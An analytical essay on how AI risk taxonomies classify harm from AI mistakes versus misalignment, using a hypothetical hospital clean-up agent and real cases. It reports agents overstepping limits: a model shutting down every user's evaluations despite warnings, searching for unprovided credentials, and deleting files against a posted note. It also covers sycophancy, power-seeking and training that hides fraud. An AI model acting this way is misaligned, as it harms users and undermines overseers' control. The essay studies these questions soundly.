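# How AI risk taxonomies since 2023 classify mistakes and malfunctions

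## What a risk taxonomy sorts, and the harms at issue

An AI risk taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts the possible harms from artificial intelligence into named groups, such as misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Researchers, companies and governments write them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) puts the number of taxonomies in the dozens, and the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of existing schemes, draws on 74. A criminal who uses AI to attack a power station is easy to place, since misuse, or something close to it, is a standard heading. Harm that nobody intended, from a system doing its ordinary work, is much harder to place, and different authors put it in quite different groups.

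Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent access to its file servers and asks it to clean up storage. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, with limited supervision.) The agent deletes a large folder with an out-of-date name and reports that it freed four terabytes, but the folder held the hospital's appointment records. For the next week the clinics do not know which patients are coming in, and some patients miss treatment.

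The incident could be classified as a mistake by the agent or a malfunction of the product. It could also be an organizational failure, since somebody at the hospital gave a new tool permission to delete things and kept no backup. Another possible cause is a market in which software companies compete to sell agents that act without asking first. None of these descriptions rules out the others, and the choice between them depends a good deal on what the classification is for.

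### What the groups are for

An engineer choosing safeguards wants harms with the same remedy grouped together. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) used this principle to build a scheme for Google DeepMind with four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse and misalignment are separate because stopping a hostile person takes different tools from stopping a hostile AI system. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering can largely address them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap and leave gaps, but this hardly matters to an engineer, who can apply both sets of safeguards in a mixed case. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) classifies remedies instead of harms, sorting 831 of them from 13 documents into four categories.

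A lawyer working out who should answer for the deleted records needs a different classification, based on what people were aware of. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on corporate knowledge and legal accountability, gives the usual distinction between recklessness and negligence. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross departure from the expected standard of conduct. Negligence is a lesser failure to take due care. A hospital manager who installed the agent after seeing it delete live data in tests looks reckless, while one who never asked for any tests looks negligent. The agent does the same thing in both cases, so a scheme based on its behaviour would put them in the same category.

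Many general taxonomies grew out of the work of people who count AI incidents, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the schemes it reviews into those that classify why a failure happened and those that classify what harm it did. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, hosts both kinds on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same event differently. Nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

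Counting incidents also raises two questions that an engineer can ignore, and Sidhu and colleagues list both as open. The first is whether the same agent wiping the records of forty hospitals in one week is one incident or forty. The second is whether a deletion counts if a technician restores the folder before anyone misses an appointment. The AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the definition from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, covers only events that lead to harm.

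Lawmakers have mostly tied legal duties to outcomes. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadline is two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. Regardless of what the agent knew, a patient's death caused by the lost appointments would have to be reported within ten days, but if the technician restored everything by lunchtime, there would probably be no duty to report.

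Under California's SB 53, a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model (one of the most capable general models) that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. Some legal writers would impose liability without proof of intent or negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), for example, sets out a case for strict liability offences for developers whose agents create society-wide risks.

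These different purposes lead the groups to classify risks differently. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety is mostly harmless and may even be useful, because different schemes help answer different questions. They worry far more about inconsistent definitions, which determine people's obligations and which somebody must eventually reconcile. Their view seems right for an archive, but less so once legislators use a category to trigger reporting duties, as California did with "loss of control", because the category's boundaries then determine who has to file a report.

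### The questions behind the headings

Under various names, authors keep asking the same few questions. In an early version from 2016, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted dangers by who caused them (a human or an AI), whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The MIT repository's causal scheme is derived from his. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, uses the same three questions, which give eight possible combinations of answers.

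The hospital case would presumably count as AI, unintentional, after deployment. "Unintentional" is ambiguous here, though, because the agent meant to delete the folder but not to cancel the clinics. An annotator has to decide which of those the label describes.

Another approach sorts harms by what the AI system knew. Shah and colleagues separate mistakes, where the system did not know its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend, from misalignment, where it did know. They also require a mistake to come from a short sequence of outputs. A deletion that takes seconds fits this definition, but an agent that books the wrong patients slightly too late for two years does not. Taxonomies tend to put slow, cumulative harm of that kind under terms such as "systemic" or "structural".

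Size usually determines whether a harm is considered at all. Shah and colleagues consider only harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, which excludes the loss of one hospital's records, whatever the agent knew. An earlier version of the RAISE Act also set a minimum, of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Finally, a taxonomy can sort harms by domain, the part of life they affect. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes one of the most widely used such schemes, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. A deleted database doesn't clearly fit any of its six groups, which cover toxic content and the way people are represented, misinformation, the safety of information, malicious use, threats to people's autonomy and integrity, and damage to the economy, society or the environment.

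*RiskNet* gives each incident several tags instead of a single heading: one for the level of risk under the EU AI Act, one for cause, and as many as needed for domain. This avoids a lot of fruitless argument over which heading an incident belongs under, but no tag records whether the agent had read a warning before it deleted something.

### Harm without power-seeking

Much of the older worry about catastrophe from AI concerns power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep control, resources or influence beyond what the assigned task calls for. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) imagines a failure that falls outside this worry. An AI system runs an electrical grid, and its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but Carlsmith considers this system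 much less dangerous than one that hacks into extra computers or resists being removed from the grid. Damage from a reactor meltdown is terrible but passive, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the clean-up.

The hospital agent belongs with the grid. Had it created a hidden administrator account so that nobody could revoke its access, it would not.

Carlsmith also gives a reason to doubt that the two stay separate. Because power helps with almost any objective, he expects an advanced agent that plans strategically towards a flawed objective to seek power by default. If he is right, strategic planning towards bad goals without power-seeking occurs mostly in weaker systems. The argument applies less when the goal is fine and the problem is a lack of information or care.

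Lack of care is now called reckless behaviour, which means pursuing a task with disregard for damage or stated limits, but without seeking power. In its April 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses "recklessness" for cases where the model appears to ignore safety limits that are explicit or common sense. In one case, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation on a server, and it took down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

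Anthropic was "fairly confident" that incidents like this were attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means, with no hidden goal behind them. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the distinction is not always clear. Early versions also searched for login credentials that nobody had given them, and whether that counts as seeking resources beyond the task depends on how broadly one interprets the task.

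Harm without power-seeking comes in at least three kinds, and small changes to the hospital story separate them.

One possible cause of the deletion is ignorance. The folder has a misleading name, and nothing the agent can see connects it to appointments, so better information would have prevented it from being deleted. Carlsmith describes a similar case in which an AI system tries to make money on the stock market, as its designer wants, but is wrong about a price. He calls this a failure of competence and does not count it as misalignment.

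Now suppose an administrator had left a note in the folder forbidding deletion without sign-off. The agent reads the note and deletes the folder anyway, because waiting would leave the job unfinished. Here the agent disregarded a known limit, and more information would not have helped. There is some evidence that real systems do this. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal activity indicates it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. In the earlier card, Anthropic uses "reckless" to describe outward behavior, generally without implying anything about the model's reasoning, whereas a court judging a person would require conscious disregard.

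The remaining kind is specification gaming, or gaming of a goal, which means satisfying the letter of an instruction or reward while defeating its purpose. Suppose the hospital scores the agent only on free disk space. That faulty score rewards the agent for deleting the biggest folder, and no note or label prevents the deletion.

These three overlap. For example, suppose nobody mentions a vase to a cleaning robot, and it knocks the vase over because the direct route is faster. The robot may have predicted the crash, in which case it wasn't ignorant. It broke a common-sense rule but no stated one. It didn't exactly game its goal either, since the floor is clean. Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous way to separate bad objectives from other causes of unintended behaviour, and nobody should expect taxonomies to have a much more precise one.

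### What happened to "accident"

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which used the word "accident" for all of this. Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a situation in which a designer had some objective in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong.

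*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) sorts accidents by what went wrong in the system's design or training. First, the designer may have specified the wrong objective. This can lead to negative side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because its objective covers only the task, or to reward hacking, such as a robot switching off its own vision because it earns reward for seeing no mess. Second, the designer may be able to judge good behaviour but unable to check it often enough. Third, the objective may be right but the system may learn badly, from limited data or from a training setting unlike the real one. This classification suited the paper's purpose of giving engineers practical problems to work on in place of speculation about superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the problems to real-world cases, looking for aspects that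 existing frameworks did not adequately address.

By 2019, people commonly divided AI risk into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the system or the system misbehaving. They added a structural perspective to examine how incentives and competition made that step likely.

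Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Someone who classifies the crash as an accident will call for more careful engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who see a structural problem, argue that regulation and legal liability must also change the pressures on engineers.

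*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still used the word "accident" for unpredictable failures of machine learning in places like hospitals and power plants. The AI researcher David Krueger objected to the word in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He argued that it suggests an unforeseeable event and so excuses developers, when he expects the real cause to be reckless and negligent deployment.

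Two other safety researchers disagreed that "accident" implies nobody is at fault. Rohin Shah pointed out that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing; to him, "structural" sounded more like nobody was at fault. Steven Byrnes observed that someone who drives with their eyes closed on a dare can still accidentally hit a shop. Shah and Byrnes have the stronger case on ordinary usage. But Krueger clarified that he was mainly objecting to the two-way split, and Byrnes agreed with him on that.

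Later authors have mostly chosen headings other than "accident". Shah was later first author of the Google DeepMind scheme, with Dafoe among his co-authors. Its four areas keep "structural risks" but replace "accident" with "mistakes" and "misalignment". *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a well-known division of catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AI, none of which is called "accident". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for governments, uses "malfunctions". Archives and regulators generally prefer "incident", which is broader because it can include deliberate harm.

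The change affects how cases are sorted as well as what the categories are called. In 2016, the hospital cases of the misleading folder and the ignored note would both have been classed as accidents. Under a test of what the agent knew, the folder case is a mistake and the note case is most likely misalignment.

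## Google DeepMind's line between a mistake and misalignment

The Google DeepMind scheme by Shah and colleagues separates misalignment from mistakes, two of its four areas, by what an agent knew.

| Area | What happens | Main driver of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI system is an adversary |
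| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that they would lead to harm the developer did not intend | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Several people, organizations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and similar pressures |

Shah and colleagues group harms by remedy, so they define their categories by abstract features, such as which actor (if any) has bad intent, rather than by subject matter. For example, a cyberattack is misuse if a hacker orders it and misalignment if the AI system launches it against its developer's wishes.

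They also write that the four areas are "not a categorization". Their example of overlap is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. Shah and colleagues therefore did not design the areas for classifying incidents, though the definitions are detailed enough to make that use tempting.

### The conditions for a mistake

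A harm counts as a mistake only if the system did not know it would cause the harm and the user neither asked for it nor wanted it. If the user did ask for it or want it, the case is misuse, even if the system did not know. For example, a burglar might ask a travel company's AI agent which customers are away next week, claiming to be planning a mailing.

The last condition is that the sequence of outputs must be short enough that the social and technical context stays roughly constant while the system produces it. This separates mistakes from structural risks, whose causes last long enough that people in principle have plenty of time to counteract them.

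Under the time condition, the harm from the hospital agent that books patients slightly too late for two years is too slow to count as a mistake, even if nothing in the agent detects the problem. In their fuller discussion, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as slow harms that no human or AI intends, which fits this case. In their summary, however, a harm is structural only if changing one system would not have prevented it. Correcting this one agent would have prevented the harm, so under the summary's definition the case fits no category. They acknowledge gaps, but slow errors by a single piece of software are a very ordinary kind of failure to leave out.

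### What counts as knowing

Shah and colleagues use "know" much more broadly than the everyday sense, in which someone knows a thing if they could tell you about it. Their notion covers both the AI system and the process that trained it. In their more precise definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. An *extrinsic reason* is something in the surroundings that nobody told the system about.

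The system does not have to be able to state an intrinsic reason. It is enough that researchers could train a probe (a small classifier) to predict the factor from the model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. Similarly, unconscious bias can affect what people do without their being able to report it.

Intrinsic reasons come in two broad kinds, though the boundary between them is blurry. One is a wrong input to training, such as a reward for the wrong behaviour. The other is a flaw in the model's beliefs or goals with some other cause, such as the way neural networks tend to generalize from examples.

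Several of the paper's examples are easy to sort with this test. An agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. An assistant makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and has not said so. Both are mistakes because the AI lacked a fact about the world.

In another example, a system designs a new compound on request, and the compound has destructive properties that the system did not know about. Shah and colleagues say this would generally be a mistake as well, since the reason for the harm is in the environment. That seems right if the property is new to science. It is less clear if the property follows from chemistry the system has already learned, but the system never worked it out. A probe cannot detect a conclusion that the system has not drawn, but the system could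 "in principle" predict the property. The definition of an intrinsic reason mentions both tests as if they always gave the same result.

Biased loan decisions are misalignment if part of the model changes its evaluation according to an applicant's protected status, such as ethnicity, because the reason for the harm is then inside the model. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is also misalignment. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, users told a model whether they liked an argument before the model commented on it, and the model's verdict matched theirs 80% of the time. Human raters may have caused this by giving better feedback to answers they agreed with, which is a wrong input to training.

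Neither the loan model nor the flattering model needs to have a plan or hostile aim. The driver given for misalignment is "The AI is an adversary", which is an odd description of a credit-scoring program that has learned a bias from old data.

### Does glue on pizza have an intrinsic cause?

Shah and colleagues' present-day example of a mistake is the AI-generated search answer that suggested adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The system failed to recognize sarcasm and passed it on as serious advice. The example is hard to reconcile with the definition of a mistake, even though it looks like an obvious one.

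Google gave its explanation in *AI Overviews*, a 2024 post about the search feature of that name. The feature combines a language model with Google's ranking of web pages, and Google built it to show only information that top results support. Google says the feature generally does not make things up, and that errors usually occur because it misreads a query, misses a nuance of language, or has few good pages on the subject to draw on. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google then made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on user-written content where it could mislead.

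Nothing the system received in the funeral example could have revealed the funeral, whereas the sarcastic forum post was part of the material behind the glue answer. A tester could have reproduced the glue failure by giving the system the same post and question, without knowing anything about the user. The glue answer therefore counts as misalignment by the standard of Shah and colleagues, who say that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on a given input, while assessing mistakes requires looking at the wider setting.

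The probe test is harder to apply. The model "knew" in the required sense if a probe could have told the sarcastic post from a sincere one. Otherwise it lacked an ability, which would make the error a mistake, since the paper attributes mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information. Google's post doesn't mention such a test. But a missing ability also comes from training, and the broad notion of knowing includes the training process. Read very strictly, that notion would turn almost every failure of ability into misalignment, which Shah and colleagues are very unlikely to have meant.

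The classification also depends on what counts as part of the AI system. The forum post was in Google's search index, which could be considered part of the system or part of its surroundings. At least some of Google's fixes changed which material could be used in an answer and did not require the model to get better at recognizing jokes.

Still, there are good practical reasons to call the glue-on-pizza advice a mistake. No adversary was involved, and the response was ordinary engineering. If the areas are meant to group harms by remedy, the advice is in the right one, but the definition of knowing does not reliably put it there.

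### Facts the system held and did not use

The same problem arises when a system has the relevant fact and fails to use it. For example, the hospital's clean-up agent might start the job by reading the note forbidding deletion, then delete the folder six hours and thousands of files later without mentioning the note anywhere in its written reasoning. A person who did this would say they had forgotten the note.

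Similarly, language models sometimes give a wrong answer despite having learned the right one in training. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) distinguish these errors from wrong answers a model gives when it lacks the knowledge. They found errors despite knowledge across models and datasets.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the probe test. They put about 1,700 factual questions to three small open models, sampled 1,000 answers per question, and trained a simple classifier on the models' hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier ranked answers better than any method based on the models' output probabilities. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for the Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked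 the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Larger models seem to have the problem too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the text that originally led up to it. It counted a fact as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. A model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig, for example, but not which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without extra reasoning before the answer. Across the models, that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

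Calderon and colleagues would say that a model does not know a fact it encodes but cannot retrieve. Shah and colleagues would apparently say that it does, since they count all information contained in the system as part of what it knows. Under a literal reading of their rule, few errors about well-documented facts would be mistakes, and the category would mostly cover errors about local facts, such as the state of one transmission line. However, these experiments tested trivia, and storing a fact about a spouse or a record label is very different from foreseeing how a deletion will affect a clinic.

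The forgetful agent's harmful output could instead be classed as a mistake. The precise definition concerns the *reasons* for a harmful output, and a stored fact that had no effect on the output is not obviously a reason for it. One of the paper's examples supports this reading. When a system splits a job into nested subproblems, the part working on one of them may lack goals and constraints that the system was using elsewhere. Shah and colleagues discuss this under mistakes, although the system as a whole had the missing information.

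Other researchers would classify the forgetful agent differently. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) classifies harms caused by agents that operate a computer, using their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. A harm is a "general mistake" if the agent was pursuing a benign goal and erred through lack of ability. Only deliberate planning towards the harmful behaviour puts it outside that group. The purpose is similar to Google DeepMind's, to find problems that better capabilities alone will not fix, but the test is far narrower. The forgetful agent's harm would count as a general mistake. If the biased loan model wrote out its reasoning, its harm would count as one too, unless the bias appeared there as a goal.

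Researchers can also ask a model which actions are harmful. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that many models chose harmful actions to meet operational goals. When asked to rate the harm on a seven-point scale, the models gave ratings broadly similar to people's, which suggests that the problem was their priorities, not their ability to recognize harm. This is good evidence against plain ignorance, but it does not establish that a model was weighing the harm when it acted. The forgetful agent would no doubt also rate deleting appointment records as harmful if asked.

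*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) does without knowledge altogether. It splits a model's error into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way every time, and variance, the tendency to go wrong inconsistently:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Failures dominated by bias look like misalignment, while failures dominated by variance resemble industrial accidents. An investigator could run the hospital agent on the same job a hundred times and see whether it deletes the folder every time or only occasionally, without examining its internals. But an agent might overload the faulty transmission line on every run only because a maintenance report was missing, so a consistent error does not necessarily indicate misalignment.

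### The case for the broad definition

The best argument for defining knowledge so broadly is that it supports *informed oversight*, which Shah and colleagues propose. An overseer learns everything the AI system knew when it produced an output, then decides whether to endorse that output. If the overseer does learn everything the system knew and always endorses correctly, that is enough to rule out misalignment. For example, when a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, the overseer can ask it to describe them. The system will either answer honestly or decide to hide them, and a decision to hide them would appear in its internal processing.

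This guarantee holds only if "everything the system knew" includes what the system cannot report. Suppose a company trains a trading system by rewarding it for making money and penalizing it only when it gets caught insider trading. Training may then select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. If knowledge included only what the system can report, its insider trading would count as a mistake, and a developer could reduce its count of misaligned behaviour by training models not to think about the harm they do. Under the broader definition, the insider trading is still misalignment, because the bad incentive can be found in the training process.

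The same reasoning applies to the forgetful hospital agent. An overseer who could read everything in the system would find the note and stop the deletion, whether the agent had forgotten the note or ignored it. The overseer could do nothing about the faulty transmission line or a compound with properties new to science, because the system did not contain the necessary information. Whether the system contained that information is a sensible dividing line for someone designing oversight.

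The definition is much less helpful to investigators of real incidents, because it depends on what a probe could find "in principle", and nobody can yet list everything that a large model knows. Shah and colleagues say they do not know whether informed oversight will work in practice. After a deletion, investigators usually have logs and the agent's written reasoning, which are enough to apply the narrower tests but often not this one.

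### How the terms changed in retelling

Google DeepMind's blog post announcing the paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), lists the four areas as misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks, with "accidents" in place of the paper's "mistakes". All four people who wrote the post also worked on the paper.

Other coverage of the paper also used the new word, "accidents". Clark (2025), in the widely read newsletter *Import AI 407*, uses it and keeps the paper's explanation, "real-world complexity". SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind outlines safety framework for future AGI development* (2025) attributes the word to the paper itself. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* uses "mistakes" in its description of the diagram and "accidents" in the caption beneath it.

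The swap changes the meaning because "accident" has long covered much more than "mistake". The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included badly specified objectives under accidents, while Google DeepMind now treats them as a source of misalignment.

The definition of misalignment also changed. In the blog post, Dragan and colleagues define it as an AI system pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. Their example is a system that, when asked to book cinema tickets, hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already occupied. This definition is narrower than the paper's and closer to what most people mean by the word. A loan model with a statistical bias pursues no goal of its own, so it is misaligned under the paper's definition but probably not under the blog post's.

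Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* describes misalignment as the AI taking action its programmers did not intend, and mistakes as the AI causing harm by accident. It omits the condition about knowledge, so the two descriptions overlap almost completely. The grid agent fits both, because its programmers did not intend it to burn out a transmission line and it did so by accident.

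Fortune's summary nearly reverses the line. Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, describes mistakes as unexpected failures due to design or training flaws. In the paper, flawed training is one of the two main kinds of intrinsic reason, and so a mark of misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of scope because they expect mistakes to cause severe harm only rarely. A reader who saw only Fortune's summary could therefore conclude that Google DeepMind had set training flaws aside, when its work on misalignment is largely about finding and correcting them.

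## Google DeepMind's case that mistakes rarely cause severe harm

Shah and colleagues rank severe harm from mistakes as significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They do not number their reasons, but the argument has five premises:

1. Where attacks are plausible, people build defences to withstand an adversary, and defences that strong should also stop errors.
2. Where there is no adversary and errors are the main worry, as in industrial safety, ordinary safety engineering is enough to make severe harm very unlikely.
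3. People will keep applying these practices when AI systems do the work.
4. Severe harm is a very high bar, since it means an incident that significantly harms humanity.
5. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so more capable systems should make fewer of them, and companies are already trying to build more capable systems.

Shah and colleagues say only that a mistake is unlikely to cause severe harm *by itself*, and they use this claim to decide what their own research should cover. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the claim and would widen "ordinary engineering practices" to ordinary practices in general. He reasons that without an intelligent adversary, people can use their own intelligence and the AI's to fix a mistake like any other problem.

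### Exceptions and safeguards

Shah and colleagues think severe harm from mistakes is most plausible in two settings. One is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without realizing what harm it would do. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life. Scientists have already warned about its dangers, but without that warning an AI system might have developed it without knowing the dangers.

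The paper's fictional example of a compound with unexpected powers is Kurt Vonnegut's ice-nine, a form of water that turns any water it touches solid. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, an interview with one of the paper's authors, Filan (2025) points out that much the same thing has happened to certain drugs, which no longer work as a result. Albanie says there may be many "unknown unknowns" that more capable models will reveal.

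The other setting combines extreme stakes with strong competitive pressure, as in military use. An army might deploy a system it knows is risky because it expects its rival to do the same.

Shah and colleagues see making AI systems more capable as the main safeguard against mistakes. They suggest three others for cases that need more assurance. Governments or companies can keep AI out of extreme-stakes settings, much as the leaders of the US and China have affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Developers can use a *shield*, which checks that each action is safe before the system carries it out. An AI system for cooling data centres had one to keep conditions within safe limits. Developers can also deploy in stages, starting in low-stakes settings and fixing problems before the stakes rise, as makers of self-driving cars do.

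These safeguards work much less well for scientific research. A shield can keep a cooling system within a range of safe temperatures, but in a laboratory it would have to account for the dangers of a compound nobody has made. It is also difficult to keep AI out of extreme-stakes research when nobody knows in advance which research that is. This exception matters because Shah and colleagues count faster scientific discovery, with many copies of an AI system working on important problems at once, among the main benefits of advanced AI.

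### Agents that already have access

Many defences against attackers work by keeping out unauthorised people, so they do little about the hospital's clean-up agent, which has a valid account and permission to delete files. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how a well-meaning operator can cause this kind of harm, for example by misconfiguring an agent or giving it an instruction as broad as "resolve all complaints". *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a shopping agent that does not understand the consequences of its actions may inadvertently exceed its implied authority, doing something its user would not have allowed.

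The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says that agents pose security challenges that existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed for. The causes it lists include errors that compound over a task with many steps. For example, an agent might misread a date in step two and then make forty authorized deletions based on the wrong date.

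Some defences do suit this problem because they limit what anyone can do, whatever their motive. A hospital could require a second person to approve any deletion above a certain size, which would stop a resentful employee and a confused agent equally well. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommends that agents have well-defined human controllers, carefully limited powers and observable actions.

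Limiting an agent's powers is harder than limiting an employee's, though. Companies usually set permissions by role, so a receptionist cannot do what a systems administrator can. Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, that fixed permissions may not work well for agents because one agent may do the work of many roles.

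The best evidence for the premise comes from Google DeepMind itself. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) report that a monitor designed for hostile agents reviewed a million coding tasks, and that most of the events it flagged came from misinterpretation or overeagerness, not adversarial intent. Defences against adversaries evidently catch some errors, but the finding covers only flagged events, so it doesn't show how many errors the monitor missed.

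### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Shah and colleagues expect safety engineering to be about as effective against AI mistakes as against human ones. But human mistakes usually happen at human speed, and ordinary software has already caused some very fast accidents.

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had missed one of Knight's eight servers when installing new trading code. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and a signal meant for the new code switched it on. The old code could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

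As a precaution, Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but nothing went wrong then because the signal arrived only on 1 August. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too.

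The security company CrowdStrike caused a much wider accident on 19 July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers had to be repaired by hand. Its own review found that a bug in the program that checks updates, in effect a shield, had let the bad file through. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages. The product could do so much damage because customers had given it deep access to their computers to defend them against hackers.

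Neither program was an AI system, and neither accident came close to harming humanity. Knight's losses fell mainly on Knight, which outside investors rescued within days, and most of CrowdStrike's customers recovered within a week or two. Both accidents are therefore consistent with the view that fast errors rarely cause severe harm. They give less support to the idea that safety engineering is the reason, because several ordinary precautions failed in both cases and the damage was limited partly by what the programs controlled (Knight's servers, for example, could only trade shares).

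### One error in many copies

Forty copies of one AI agent share the same flaws, so they might well delete the appointment records at forty hospitals on the same morning, which forty clerks are unlikely to do. The following illustration of why this matters uses invented figures.

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each take 100 important actions a day, for a total of one million. The agent gets one action in 10,000 wrong, and safeguards miss one error in 100. The expected number of harmful errors is the product of the three figures:

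$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = 1 \text{ per day}$$

If the errors are independent, the harm is spread out over time. On a typical day, at most one or two hospitals lose some records. The chance of ten or more harmful errors on the same day is about 1 in 9 million.

Now suppose the copies share a flaw. They work perfectly on 9,999 days out of 10,000, but on the remaining day some unusual condition, such as a change in a date format, makes every copy get every action wrong. The average error rate is still one in 10,000. If the safeguards still miss only one error in 100, the average number of harmful errors is still one a day, but they all arrive together:

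$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 1 \times \frac{1}{100} = 10{,}000 \text{ on one day in about 27 years}$$

If the safeguard is another copy of the same model and has the same blind spot, it approves every action, and all one million errors get through.

An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a disaster. When one hospital loses its records, neighbouring hospitals can take its patients, but not if they lost theirs the same morning. Real errors probably fall between these two extremes, since copies of an agent work with different files and instructions.

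Staged deployment helps with a shared flaw if the flaw shows up quickly, as CrowdStrike's would have on the first few computers. It helps much less if the flaw appears only under an unusual condition, as Knight's did. Using different models for the work and the checking would help in both cases, if the models fail in different ways.

Shah and colleagues do not discuss errors shared across copies of an AI system in their argument about mistakes. Elsewhere in the paper, they observe that merely automating human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. This is a good reason to doubt that safety engineering will work as well on AI mistakes as it has on human ones.

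### Competitive pressure outside the military

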